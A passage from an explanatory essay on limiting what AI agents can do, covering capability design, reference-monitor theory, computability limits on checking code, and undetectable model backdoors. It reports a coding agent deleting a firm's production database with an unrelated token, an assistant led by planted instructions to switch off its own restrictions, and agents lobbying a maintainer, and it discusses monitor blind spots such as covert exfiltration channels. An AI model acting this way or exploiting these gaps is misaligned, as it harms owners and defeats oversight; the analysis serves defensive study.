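The same remedy works for part of the build server's job. The server can run the agent's tests with only the capabilities that the agent could have supplied itself, which don't include the secrets. Deployment is different, because the server has to use its own access to install code that the agent wrote. The firm intends the server to use its own authority on the agent's behalf, so there is no mix-up over whose authority is being used.

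### A settings file and a token

Two recent incidents involved agents that could do more than their owners had intended. The first involved a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The official record, CVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity 7.8 out of 10 and describes it only as a command injection that let an attacker run code on the user's machine. CNVD's *Microsoft GitHub Copilot远程代码执行漏洞*, an entry in a Chinese vulnerability database, gives more detail. Planted instructions could lead the assistant to switch off its own restrictions by editing a settings file in the project. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* notes that Copilot could modify project files without the user's approval.

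The assistant therefore had permission to edit files in a project, and editing one of those files gave it the authority to run anything. This gap was easy to close because a coding assistant has no need to edit its own approval settings, and Anderson's first requirement was that programs must not be able to alter the mechanism that checks them. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The office agent's configuration file is a harder case because editing it is part of the agent's job.

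The other incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups on the same volume with a single request to Railway, its hosting provider. According to Crane's explanation, quoted in IP Carrier (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.

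The Daily WTF explains that Railway's tokens had no fine-grained permissions. Even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment, so a token created for changing domain settings could also delete the live data. Railway later restored the data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

The token permitted deleting the volume, so the request would have passed a check against it. PocketOS had misjudged the token's permissions, and a narrower token would have prevented this deletion. But the incident also shows why tokens complicate any analysis of authority. In Miller and Shapiro's model, data gives a program information but never access, whereas a token is data that gives access to any program that reads it. An agent that learns a token de facto also acquires its rights, so the take-grant model should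 treat a file containing a token as something the reader can take rights from. Likewise, once the agent has read the firm's database password in a build report, it no longer needs the build server to reach the database.

### How far capability design closes the gap

An advocate of capabilities could reply that most of this excess authority comes from bad design. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" passes two file names to the program cp, which needs all of the user's authority over files because the user might name any of them. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to cat already open, so cat needs nothing else. On today's systems cat still runs with all of the user's authority, but a capability system would give it only those two files.

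*Robust Composition* (2006), Miller's doctoral thesis, extends this approach to programs that don't trust each other and run on different machines. The aim is to let them cooperate as intended while limiting the damage they can do to each other. In a capability system, a program can get access only from something that already has it. Someone can therefore run untrusted code with only the capabilities they choose to give it, and Miller and Shapiro show how to confine a program this way without inspecting its code.

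This is a good answer to several of the cases so far. If the firm had started check.py with access to only the test database and the report file, the script could not have sent out the customer list, whatever the agent had written in it. PocketOS could have kept its token out of the agent's reach.

The method depends on being able to create the intermediary, or at least to choose its surroundings. Miller and Shapiro say they do not propose to confine what people give to "uncontrolled subjects", meaning those that already exist and have their own connections. Alice can give such a subject access that she can later withdraw, but she can't take away rights it already had.

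The supplier's clerk is an uncontrolled subject. The clerk could redirect shipments before the agent sent any email, and the firm cannot prevent this. In the graph, the agent writes to the clerk's mailbox, the clerk reads it, and the clerk can change the shipping orders, so the bound is "maybe". To tighten the bound, the firm would need to know how the clerk behaves, for instance that the clerk always telephones before changing an address. People follow such rules, but less reliably than a caretaker program does.

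People are harder to recruit than build servers because a person may refuse, while a build server follows its configuration. Bishop and Snyder suggested counting how many subjects have to cooperate in a transfer, since a large group is harder to enlist than a small one. But agents can try to persuade people. Bhushan (2026) reports in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents' unsanctioned actions included a campaign to get a human maintainer to approve a code contribution.

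If the intermediary is another AI agent, the answer depends on who runs it. Suppose the firm also has a bookkeeping agent that can read customers' accounts but can't send email. The office agent can email the supplier but can't read the accounts. The firm started both agents and chose their permissions, so capability design does limit what each can reach. But both can read and write a shared task list. The bookkeeping agent could copy an account into the list, and the office agent could email it to the supplier. Nobody can rule this out by reading the language model, the way Alice can by reading her caretaker. For a reliable bound, the firm has to treat the two agents as a single program with both sets of permissions.

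If the other agent belongs to the supplier, the firm can't compute even that much. It doesn't know what the supplier's agent has permission to do, so it can't draw the graph.

Capability design also leaves in place whatever authority the task requires. Given only its two open files, cat can still write nonsense to bar.txt. An agent that maintains the order-tracking program must be able to change how the program handles order records, and an agent that can repair that code can usually also break it. The firm could put a caretaker between the program and the database to block deletions beyond, say, ten records a night. This would greatly reduce the agent's authority, but the agent could still cause up to ten records to be wrongly deleted each night.

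## Which policies a monitor can enforce

A caretaker that blocks deletions beyond ten a night has to keep count of those it has already allowed. A monitor with memory can enforce rules that a monitor judging each action alone cannot, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending email after reading customer accounts. But part of the argument against relying on complete mediation is that the events so far often don't determine whether an action breaks a policy about later effects. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which policies a monitor can enforce, and their theorems support that claim less directly than one might expect.

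### Traces, safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of events in one run of a system. It may be infinite, because some programs run until someone switches them off, and treating those runs as endless simplifies the mathematics. A property classifies each trace as acceptable or unacceptable, independently of other traces.

A safety property is one whose every violation shows in some finite stretch of behaviour that nothing later can undo. If $P$ is the set of acceptable traces, then $P$ is a safety property when

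$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some finite prefix } \sigma' \text{ of } \sigma \text{ has no continuation in } P.$$

Such a $\sigma'$ is a bad prefix. "At most ten deletions a night" is a safety property, and the eleventh deletion in a night completes a bad prefix. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because every finite trace has some acceptable continuation. "The agent eventually runs an audit" is a liveness property because, however long the agent has gone without an audit, it could still run one later.

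### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) asks when a mechanism can enforce a policy by watching a program's steps and stopping the program if the next step would break it. The mechanism can use the program's steps so far, but it can't analyse the program's text to determine what else the program might do.

Three constraints follow. The mechanism has to evaluate each run by itself, because it observes only one. It can't allow an unacceptable stretch on the grounds that later steps could make the run acceptable, because the program might stop before then. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Schneider proved that any policy meeting all three constraints is a safety property, so a mechanism of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

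He also showed how to write such policies down as automata. His first example, for a program that might leak files, forbids sending messages after reading a file:

$$\overset{\text{not FileRead}}{\circlearrowright}\;\; \boxed{\text{no file read}} \;\xrightarrow{\;\;\text{FileRead}\;\;}\; \boxed{\text{file read}} \;\;\overset{\text{not Send}}{\circlearrowleft}$$

The automaton starts on the left and follows the arrow that matches each step of the program. Until the program reads a file, it may do anything, including send. The first file read moves the automaton to the right, where no arrow matches a Send, so the monitor stops the program if it then tries to send. The monitor needs only one bit of memory for this policy, to record whether the program has read a file.

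Schneider warned that the automaton's definition of Send has to include every way the system offers to send a message, and that there may be many, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The attack on Claude Code that used ping sent the secret keys out in a look-up of a machine's name. An automaton whose definition of Send covered only email and web requests would have allowed that look-up.

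Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. Suppose a policy requires that nobody wait more than 60 seconds for a shared resource. The 61st second completes a bad prefix, and the monitor can predict this but can't stop time from passing. If the policy instead limits the wait to a number of the program's own steps, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program. So a monitor must be able to both observe and control the event that completes a violation.

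### Policies about more than one run

Some policies aren't properties at all, because no single trace can violate them. The best known is noninterference, which dates from 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For secrets, this means that any two runs which differ only in the secret must look the same to the observer:

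$$\text{public}(r_1)=\text{public}(r_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{view}(r_1)=\text{view}(r_2)\quad\text{for all runs } r_1, r_2.$$

Suppose the office agent emails the supplier an order for 40 crates. Whether the order reveals anything to the supplier about a confidential contract depends on what the agent would have ordered without the contract, but the trace contains only the order for 40.

Blocking runs can even create a leak. Suppose the contract may or may not exist, the order may be large or small, and all four combinations can occur. The supplier then can't tell from the order's size whether the contract exists. If a monitor blocks large orders without a contract and small orders with one, the size reveals whether the contract exists, even though the monitor has added no new runs. Blocking runs never breaks a safety property, because it can't add a bad prefix.

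*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which a user approves the exact text of an agent's reply, and the approval permits one send. A planted instruction makes the model try to send private data first. The monitor blocks this unless the data matches the approved reply exactly, in which case the reply is sent one step early. An attacker who can see when the reply is sent learns whether the two match.

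Full noninterference would also rule out useful agents. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but ignores instructions planted in what it reads. The real agent counts as relatively secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak.

This property is still defined by comparing runs, but Dongol proves that a rule about single runs can guarantee it. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof covers agents whose plan is fixed before that first read, and it assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule set in advance. It allows the attacker to see the content and order of messages but not their timing.

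The rule is essentially Schneider's automaton, with "reads untrusted content" in place of FileRead. It is stricter than the policy it is meant to enforce, so an agent under it can't email a reply after reading a message from outside. The theorem also doesn't cover an injection that makes the agent do damage without leaking anything, such as committing a harmful clean-up function.

### Holding actions back

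A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than stop a run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. An edit automaton can report to the program that an action has succeeded while holding it back, then carry it out once the sequence of actions turns out to be acceptable.

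A monitor that can hold back an agent's actions can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. Suppose the policy is that once the agent does anything, it must eventually run an audit. The monitor holds all the agent's actions until the agent runs the audit, then releases them. If the agent never runs the audit, none of its actions take effect.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for what they call renewal properties, subject to some technical conditions. In a renewal property, an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. The monitor releases the actions it is holding whenever the trace so far is acceptable. This keeps happening in an acceptable infinite trace, so all of its actions eventually go through. If it stops happening, the trace is unacceptable, and the monitor holds the remaining actions forever.

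Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property. A program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on. It eventually closes every file, but some file is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the next batch.

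The method also requires that nothing outside the monitor needs to respond to an action while the monitor is holding it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Similarly, the office agent's monitor can't wait to see what the build server does with a commit before releasing it, because the server acts only on commits it has received. Holding an action can still allow time for other checks, such as a person's approval.

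### Recognising a violation and predicting one

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared three ways of enforcing a policy: monitoring a program as it runs, analysing it before it runs, and rewriting it. They modelled the untrusted program as a Turing machine that records its observable events on a special tape.

An analysis that has to accept or reject every program in finite time can enforce exactly the decidable policies, those for which some algorithm always gives the right answer. A monitor can also enforce some undecidable policies. One example is the policy that a program never writes to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do so, but a monitor can enforce the policy by stopping a program when it is about to write there.

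Earlier work held that monitors can enforce exactly the policies in a class called coRE. A policy is in coRE if some procedure halts on every program that violates the policy and runs forever on every program that doesn't. Hamlen and colleagues showed that this class is too large, because a monitor must also intervene before the violation occurs, and the intervention must not itself violate the policy.

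Their example is a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. A program signals that it has finished by announcing a release, and the service then lends the resource to another program. The policy forbids any program to use the resource after releasing it. There are two ways to check this:

- At the release, work out whether the program could ever use the resource again. That would prevent the harm, but no algorithm can do it for every program.
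- Wait for a use that follows a release. This is easy, but by then another program may already have the resource.

Both checks reject the same programs, and the policy is coRE, but the second check detects the violation too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues concluded that the policies a monitor can enforce are those that are both coRE and enforceable by a program rewriter.

The boot-sector policy is easy to enforce because the harmful act itself reaches the monitor. When the harm is a downstream effect, the last event the monitor controls comes before the harm, as with the release, so the monitor would have to predict what follows.

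Rewriting can sometimes avoid the need to predict. Suppose a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist. Monitors can't enforce this, because doing so requires comparing two runs of unlimited length. A rewriter can change the program so that directory listings leave the file out, without predicting how the program would have reacted to it. The firm can do something similar by keeping a secret out of its agent's reach, as capability design does.

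### Gates for actions that cannot be undone

An agent's payments and emails take effect at once, and no monitor can recall them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts the older theory to this case. His running example is an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three policies:

- P1: never email personal information to a recipient who isn't on an approved list.
- P2: never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
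- P3: send nothing after the user has withdrawn access.

A gate allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action based on the history of actions that have already taken effect. Ray requires the gate to be sound, meaning that no bad prefix ever takes effect, and transparent, meaning that it never alters a run that complies with the policy.

For P2 and P3 the gate needs only counters, a reliable clock and a record of whether the user has withdrawn access. For P1 it has to know whether a text contains personal information. Ray represents such facts as a fixed list $\Pi$ of yes-or-no answers that something else supplies. His Theorem 1 is that, for any policy $P$ that permits at least one trace,

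$$P \text{ is enforceable} \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathsf{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi].$$

$\mathrm{Good}(P)$ is the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix. $\mathsf{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ is the class of sets that an automaton can recognise using finitely many states, some registers for storing data, and counters. The automaton may also apply the tests in $\mathcal{T}$, such as whether a total is below a cap, and consult the answers in $\Pi$.

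One half of the proof is simple. Given such an automaton, the gate runs it alongside the agent and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix.

For the other half, suppose that a gate enforces a policy that isn't a safety property. Some forbidden trace $x$ then has no bad prefix, so every finite beginning of $x$ could still turn into a compliant run. If the agent proposes the actions of $x$ in order, transparency therefore requires the gate to allow each one. The gate ends up allowing all of $x$, which contradicts soundness. Ray shows that a gate that decides at random or substitutes other actions still can't enforce policies beyond safety properties.

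His example of a policy no such gate can enforce is that every payment must eventually be confirmed. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide at once. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it. If it blocks the payment, it has altered a run in which the agent would have confirmed. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation came, but only if the payment can wait. The firm could instead require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property. That works if the confirmation is a manager's approval, but not if it is the supplier's receipt, which comes only after payment.

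Ray also examines whether people can check a policy before relying on it. A basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything, since a rule that never does is probably a mistake. He proves that no algorithm can answer this for every policy if the policy language has two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so a rule can be written to start blocking actions exactly when a given program halts. A gate can still enforce a policy in this language step by step, but the people who wrote the policy may be unable to find out whether it ever blocks anything.

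The check is possible if counters only go up and the policy compares each of them only with fixed numbers. Once a total has passed its cap, its exact size no longer matters, so the analysis has finitely many cases to consider. If each recipient has a separate counter, a cap can fail for some recipient exactly when it can fail for a single recipient considered alone. An algorithm can then run the check with a reasonable amount of memory, though it might take a long time. This restricted language can express P2, P3 and the rule that a user must log in before gaining access.

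### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

Memory matters most when each action is acceptable but the combination is not. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes a run of an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. The agent estimates how the camera moved, uses the estimate to pick out moving objects, and checks the format of the result. Every call is allowed and the result passes the format check, but the agent has broken a rule that required it to validate the motion estimate before using it. A faulty estimate could make the car treat a pedestrian as part of the background.

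VIGIL turns tool calls into a trace and compares each new call with rules about order and data. On 152 labelled runs, it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of the runs it flagged contained real violations. The final comparison is deterministic, so the errors presumably arise when software translates tool calls into events or English instructions into rules. If a rule requires a later step, VIGIL can check compliance only at the end of the run, which is the difficulty Ray found with confirmations.

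Palumbo and colleagues' monitor keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others, including events from different agents. It might allow an email that depends only on a public document but block the same email if the agent had also read an untrusted document and a sensitive file. If the firm's bookkeeping agent copies a customer's account into the shared task list and the office agent reads the list, the graph connects the account to the office agent's next email. The firm no longer has to assume that every email might contain an account, provided that both agents report all their events to the same monitor.

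The table below compares four sequences in which each step has permission:

| Sequence | What the monitor can use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes many small payments to one recipient | A running total | It blocks the payment that passes the cap |
| One agent copies an account to the task list, and another tries to email it | A graph covering both agents | It blocks the email |
| The agent commits the clean-up function, and the build server deletes records that night | The commit, but not the deletion | It misses the deletion |
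| The agent emails a new address, and the clerk redirects a shipment | The email, but not the clerk's decision | It misses the redirection |

The monitor can block the final step in the first two sequences. In the others, that step happens where the monitor can't block it, and keeping a longer record of the agent's own actions doesn't help. Li and colleagues note that VIGIL also can't observe what happens inside a script.

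A monitor with memory can still reduce the damage in the third sequence. The firm could forbid new code from going live while the nightly backup is off. This rule allows either the agent's commit or its edit to the configuration alone, but the monitor would block whichever came second. The build server might still delete records on another night, but the firm would have a copy of them.

### When an event can stand in for an effect

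A policy against downstream harm can be a safety property, so the fact that monitors enforce only safety properties doesn't rule out enforcing it. "No shipment goes to the wrong warehouse" is a safety property if the trace includes what the supplier does, because a wrong delivery completes a bad prefix that nothing later can undo. The firm's monitor, which doesn't observe the delivery, can't enforce the policy because the delivery is outside its control, like the passing of time in Schneider's example.

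Let $h$ be everything the monitor has seen when the agent proposes its email to the supplier, including the email itself. The monitor's decision depends only on $h$, which is the same whether or not the clerk will check the new address. The monitor must therefore make the same decision in both cases, whatever language its policy is written in. If it allows the email, it fails to prevent the harm when the clerk doesn't check, and if it blocks the email, it stops a harmless message when the clerk does.

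The firm can therefore restrict the effect only through a predicate on $h$ that stands in for it. Some stand-ins are nearly perfect, such as a check for edits to the backup setting that reliably prevent the backup. Others are too broad, such as blocking every email that mentions a new delivery address, which would prevent the redirected shipment but also delay the next genuine change of address. The firm could also ask a judge whether the email is likely to mislead the clerk, but the judge will sometimes be wrong.

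The theorems don't supply this predicate. Schneider takes the definition of Send as given, and Palumbo and colleagues assume that the facts reaching their monitor are true and that the policy matches what the user intends. Ray states that $\Pi$ gives the gate no other facts about meaning, and he treats fallible judges in a separate, statistical part of the paper. His first theorem guarantees that a gate can enforce P1 perfectly if $\Pi$ correctly identifies which texts contain personal information. A gate could also enforce "never send an email that will mislead the clerk" if $\Pi$ correctly identified which emails will do so, but nobody has those answers to put in it.

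Hamlen and colleagues distinguish between a mechanism that fails because it can't observe the events that matter and one that fails because it lacks the computing power to draw the right conclusion from what it observes. The monitor fails on the email for the first reason, because nothing in $h$ determines what the clerk will do. Its failure on the clean-up function is closer to the second. The monitor has the function's full text when the agent commits it, and if it also had the order database and the server's settings, it would have everything that determines which records the function deletes that night.

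## Judging code before it runs

The clean-up function's deletions, unlike the clerk's decision, are fully determined by information a checker could have. A checker with all of that information can still fail to predict the deletions, but only because it can't work them out.

The claim that a checker often cannot tell what an artifact will do needs separate evidence for code. Computability theory supports only the weaker claim that no checker works for every program. Only measurement can show how often checkers fail on the programs that agents actually write.

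### Halting and harm

The theory starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Suppose an algorithm $D$ could determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program $G$ that reads a program's text and uses $D$ to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. $G$ loops forever if $D$ answers yes and stops if $D$ answers no. When $G$ reads its own text, it stops exactly when $D$ answers that it won't. $D$ is wrong about $G$, so no such algorithm exists.

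Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. He proved that if a property depends on what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the argument to harm. For any program $T$ and input $I$, they construct a program HaltHarm that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something that harms people. The isolated run harms nobody, so

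$$\mathrm{HaltHarm}(T,I)\ \text{harms people} \iff T\ \text{halts on}\ I.$$

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" (Alfonseca et al., 2021) considers a program that runs a second, harmless program and then does harm. The first program does harm only if the second one halts, so an algorithm that recognised every harmful program would solve the halting problem. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, since such a machine could run any program.

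CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can likewise reason about a particular program and write it so that it is easy to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves accept that approximate checkers might bring the error rate close to zero, but not eliminate errors.

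The objection holds for the clean-up function, which goes through the order table once and stops. A competent programmer can work out what it does to any given row. But the firm's monitor has to judge whatever code the agent commits, including code the agent wrote because of a planted instruction.

### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper in this position. An AI assistant submits programs, and the gatekeeper may read them and run them for as long as it likes before deciding whether to admit them. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper considers three norms:

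- Safety: the program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same sequence of values whichever of two values a secret has.
- Response: the program eventually answers every request.

Let $B(p,t)$ mean that program $p$ performs the forbidden operation within $t$ steps, let $\mathrm{Out}(p,h)$ be everything $p$ publishes when the secret is $h$, and let $A(p,n,t)$ mean that $p$ answers request $n$ within $t$ steps. The norms are then

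$$\forall t\ \neg B(p,t), \qquad \mathrm{Out}(p,0)=\mathrm{Out}(p,1), \qquad \forall n\ \exists t\ A(p,n,t).$$

Every violation of the safety norm has a certificate, the number of steps after which the forbidden operation occurs, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. Not every safe program has a certificate that can be checked. HaltHarm, for example, runs $T$ on $I$ and then performs the forbidden operation, so it is safe exactly when $T$ never halts on $I$. If every safe program had a certificate, somebody could run $T$ on $I$ and search for a certificate at the same time. Eventually either $T$ would halt or the search would succeed, which would solve the halting problem.

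For both confidentiality and response, some compliant programs and some violating programs have no certificate. For example, suppose a program publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs another computation and publishes 0 only if that computation finishes. The program leaks the secret if and only if the computation never finishes, and running it for a finite time can't establish that it never will.

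Pérez-Acle gives a general rule for norms about visible behaviour. Evidence can confirm compliance exactly when some finite record of what the program did settles each case, nothing the program does later can undo it, and a machine can list the records that count. Norm writers should therefore prefer to require visible actions, such as publishing a signed attestation before the program acts. Norms that require a program never to do something, or always eventually to do it, don't fit this form.

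Even short, clear code can pose this difficulty. One of Pérez-Acle's programs goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, is that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. It ran for a million steps without a violation, as expected, because mathematicians had found no counterexample below $4\times10^{18}$. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but a programmer could write a similar one around another open problem.

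Adding more rules still leaves some safe programs uncertified. For any sound set of rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rules certified this program, it would perform the forbidden operation, and the rules would be unsound. So they never certify it, the search never ends, and the program is safe. In a test with four simple certifiers, each of these programs was only about 950 characters longer than the certifier that failed to certify it.

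### The cost of a time limit

Real systems usually stop a program after some number of steps $T$. This limit makes all three norms decidable, provided the response norm also covers a fixed number of requests, because the gatekeeper can run the program for $T$ steps and observe what it does.

One might hope to save time by reading the code instead. Pérez-Acle proves that this can't work for every program. Let $D$ be a checker that is always right about whether a program stays safe for $T$ steps. Let $d_T$ be a program that runs $D$ on its own text and then does the opposite of what $D$ predicted. If $D$ finished early, $d_T$ would have time to prove it wrong. $D$ must therefore use up nearly all the time available. On a machine where one program can simulate another efficiently, its running time satisfies

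$$t_D(d_T,T)\ \ge\ \frac{T}{c}-O(\log T),$$

where $c$ depends on the checker but not on $T$. The length of $d_T$ grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so a very short program can force a very long check.

A corollary compares such a checker with a sandbox that runs the program for $T$ steps and blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. In the worst case, a checker that is always right can be faster than the sandbox by only a constant factor. Any checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

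*Tether* already has this drawback because it runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. That is practical for a command that takes seconds, but the firm's order-tracking program will run for years. A test on Monday's copy of the database also can't show what the clean-up function will do to Friday's orders. This second problem doesn't arise in the theorem because its gatekeeper knows the program's inputs in advance.

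The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much either. A machine with $m$ bits has $2^m$ possible states, so a program that runs for more than $2^m$ steps must repeat a state, and after that it can do nothing new. But with only 100 bits, reaching that point could take about $10^{30}$ steps.

### Random programs and hostile ones

These theorems are about the worst case. To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and ran each for a limited number of steps.

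Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden operation almost at once. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program of 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24 instructions. A 16-step test missed 2.9% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

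However long the confidentiality test ran, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. The wrongly rejected programs all publish the same endless sequence for both values of the secret but at different speeds, so the two outputs look different whenever the test stops.

Pérez-Acle got the opposite result when testing eight gatekeepers on programs built to contradict them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the whole limit was always right, while the seven faster ones were always wrong. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

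The agent's commits don't closely resemble either population, since nobody writes code by choosing instructions at random. But the contrast suggests that it matters whether the agent made an honest mistake or followed a planted instruction. An attacker doesn't need self-reference, because code that behaves well until a date after the test ends would pass just as easily.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

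An attacker can also hide behaviour with cryptography, most easily in trained models, which an agent may commit along with ordinary code. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by altering the input slightly. The company then sells applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change. The bank can test the model on ordinary applications and find nothing wrong.

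One of their constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures. The altered model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can forge a signature, so testers who can only query the model can't find even one input on which it differs from the original. Somebody who could read the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

A stronger construction, which works for some networks with a single hidden layer, hides the tampering even from a reader who has the complete network and its training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, the reader would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

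Later work has extended and narrowed these results. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) plant backdoors in a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Even unlimited computing power gives a detector almost no advantage. Unlike the earlier backdoors, these let their owner find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Kaneko proves that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If training can learn the backdoor's trigger from labelled examples, a defender who can obtain as many can learn it in the same way.

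Sometimes it is possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. They illustrate the method with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, one picks a random number $u$ and has $P$ compute

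$$(x+u)+(y-u).$$

The random number cancels out, and an attacker who planted an error at a particular $x$ and $y$ can't steer the calculation towards it. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a wrong result very unlikely.

The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that the method could work on real models. The method needs the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function of the inputs. The clean-up function has no such structure, because the firm can't use the right answers for randomly chosen orders to work out whether to delete a different one.

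### Refusing what the checker cannot clear

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Let $P$ be the set of programs it may admit, and $O$ the smaller set of programs it is obliged to admit. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can always reach a decision, meet all its obligations and admit nothing forbidden exactly when some set $A$ satisfies

$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P$$

and an algorithm can decide what belongs to $A$. If the gatekeeper may leave programs waiting forever, it is enough that every member of $A$ has a certificate.

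Before running eBPF extensions, which are small programs that users load into the kernel, the Linux kernel already checks them. A verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

How many safe programs a checker rejects depends on how good it is. In one experiment, Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine with three, four or five states. The simplest rule admitted only machines that contained no forbidden operation. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe ones it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the machines grew. More sophisticated methods, which could certify programs as safe or unsafe, did so for 98.2% of 483,641 short programs and made no mistakes.

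The firm could use such a rule for part of the agent's work. A checker can easily recognise a commit that changes only the wording on a screen. But a rule that refused all code that can delete records would refuse every clean-up function, including the one the firm wants.

### Restricting the language

The firm could also limit what agents can express. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) distinguishes the effects a system can produce from the effects its policy covers. Ordinary programming languages let programs act on the world directly, so programs may produce effects that the policy doesn't yet cover. McCann proposes making the two sets identical by separating computation from effects.

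*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes a programming language in which programs can compute anything but can't send an email or delete a record directly. They can only produce an intent, a piece of data that lists an action, its target, its parameters and its context. Separate software checks each intent against a policy, records its decision, and allows the action, denies it or refers it to someone else. The paper proves that a program can't cause any effect without first getting an "allow" decision.

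Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that decision, because the policy checks a finite piece of data rather than the behaviour of a program. McCann acknowledges that this is trivially true. The contribution is a language in which programs can act only through this check.

*The Two Boundaries* overstates the case against ordinary monitors, though. McCann infers from Rice's theorem that no monitor can always determine whether a program's next action will break a policy. But as the boot-sector policy showed, a monitor doesn't have to predict a forbidden action if it can recognise the action when the program attempts it. The proposed language also relies on this when it checks each intent.

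The design would still help the office firm. If check.py were written in such a language, uploading the customer list would require an intent, so a monitor at the tool layer could detect the upload when the script ran. If the order-tracking program were written in it too, each deletion by the clean-up function would also be a boundary event, and the monitor could judge the deletion itself instead of trying to predict it from a commit.

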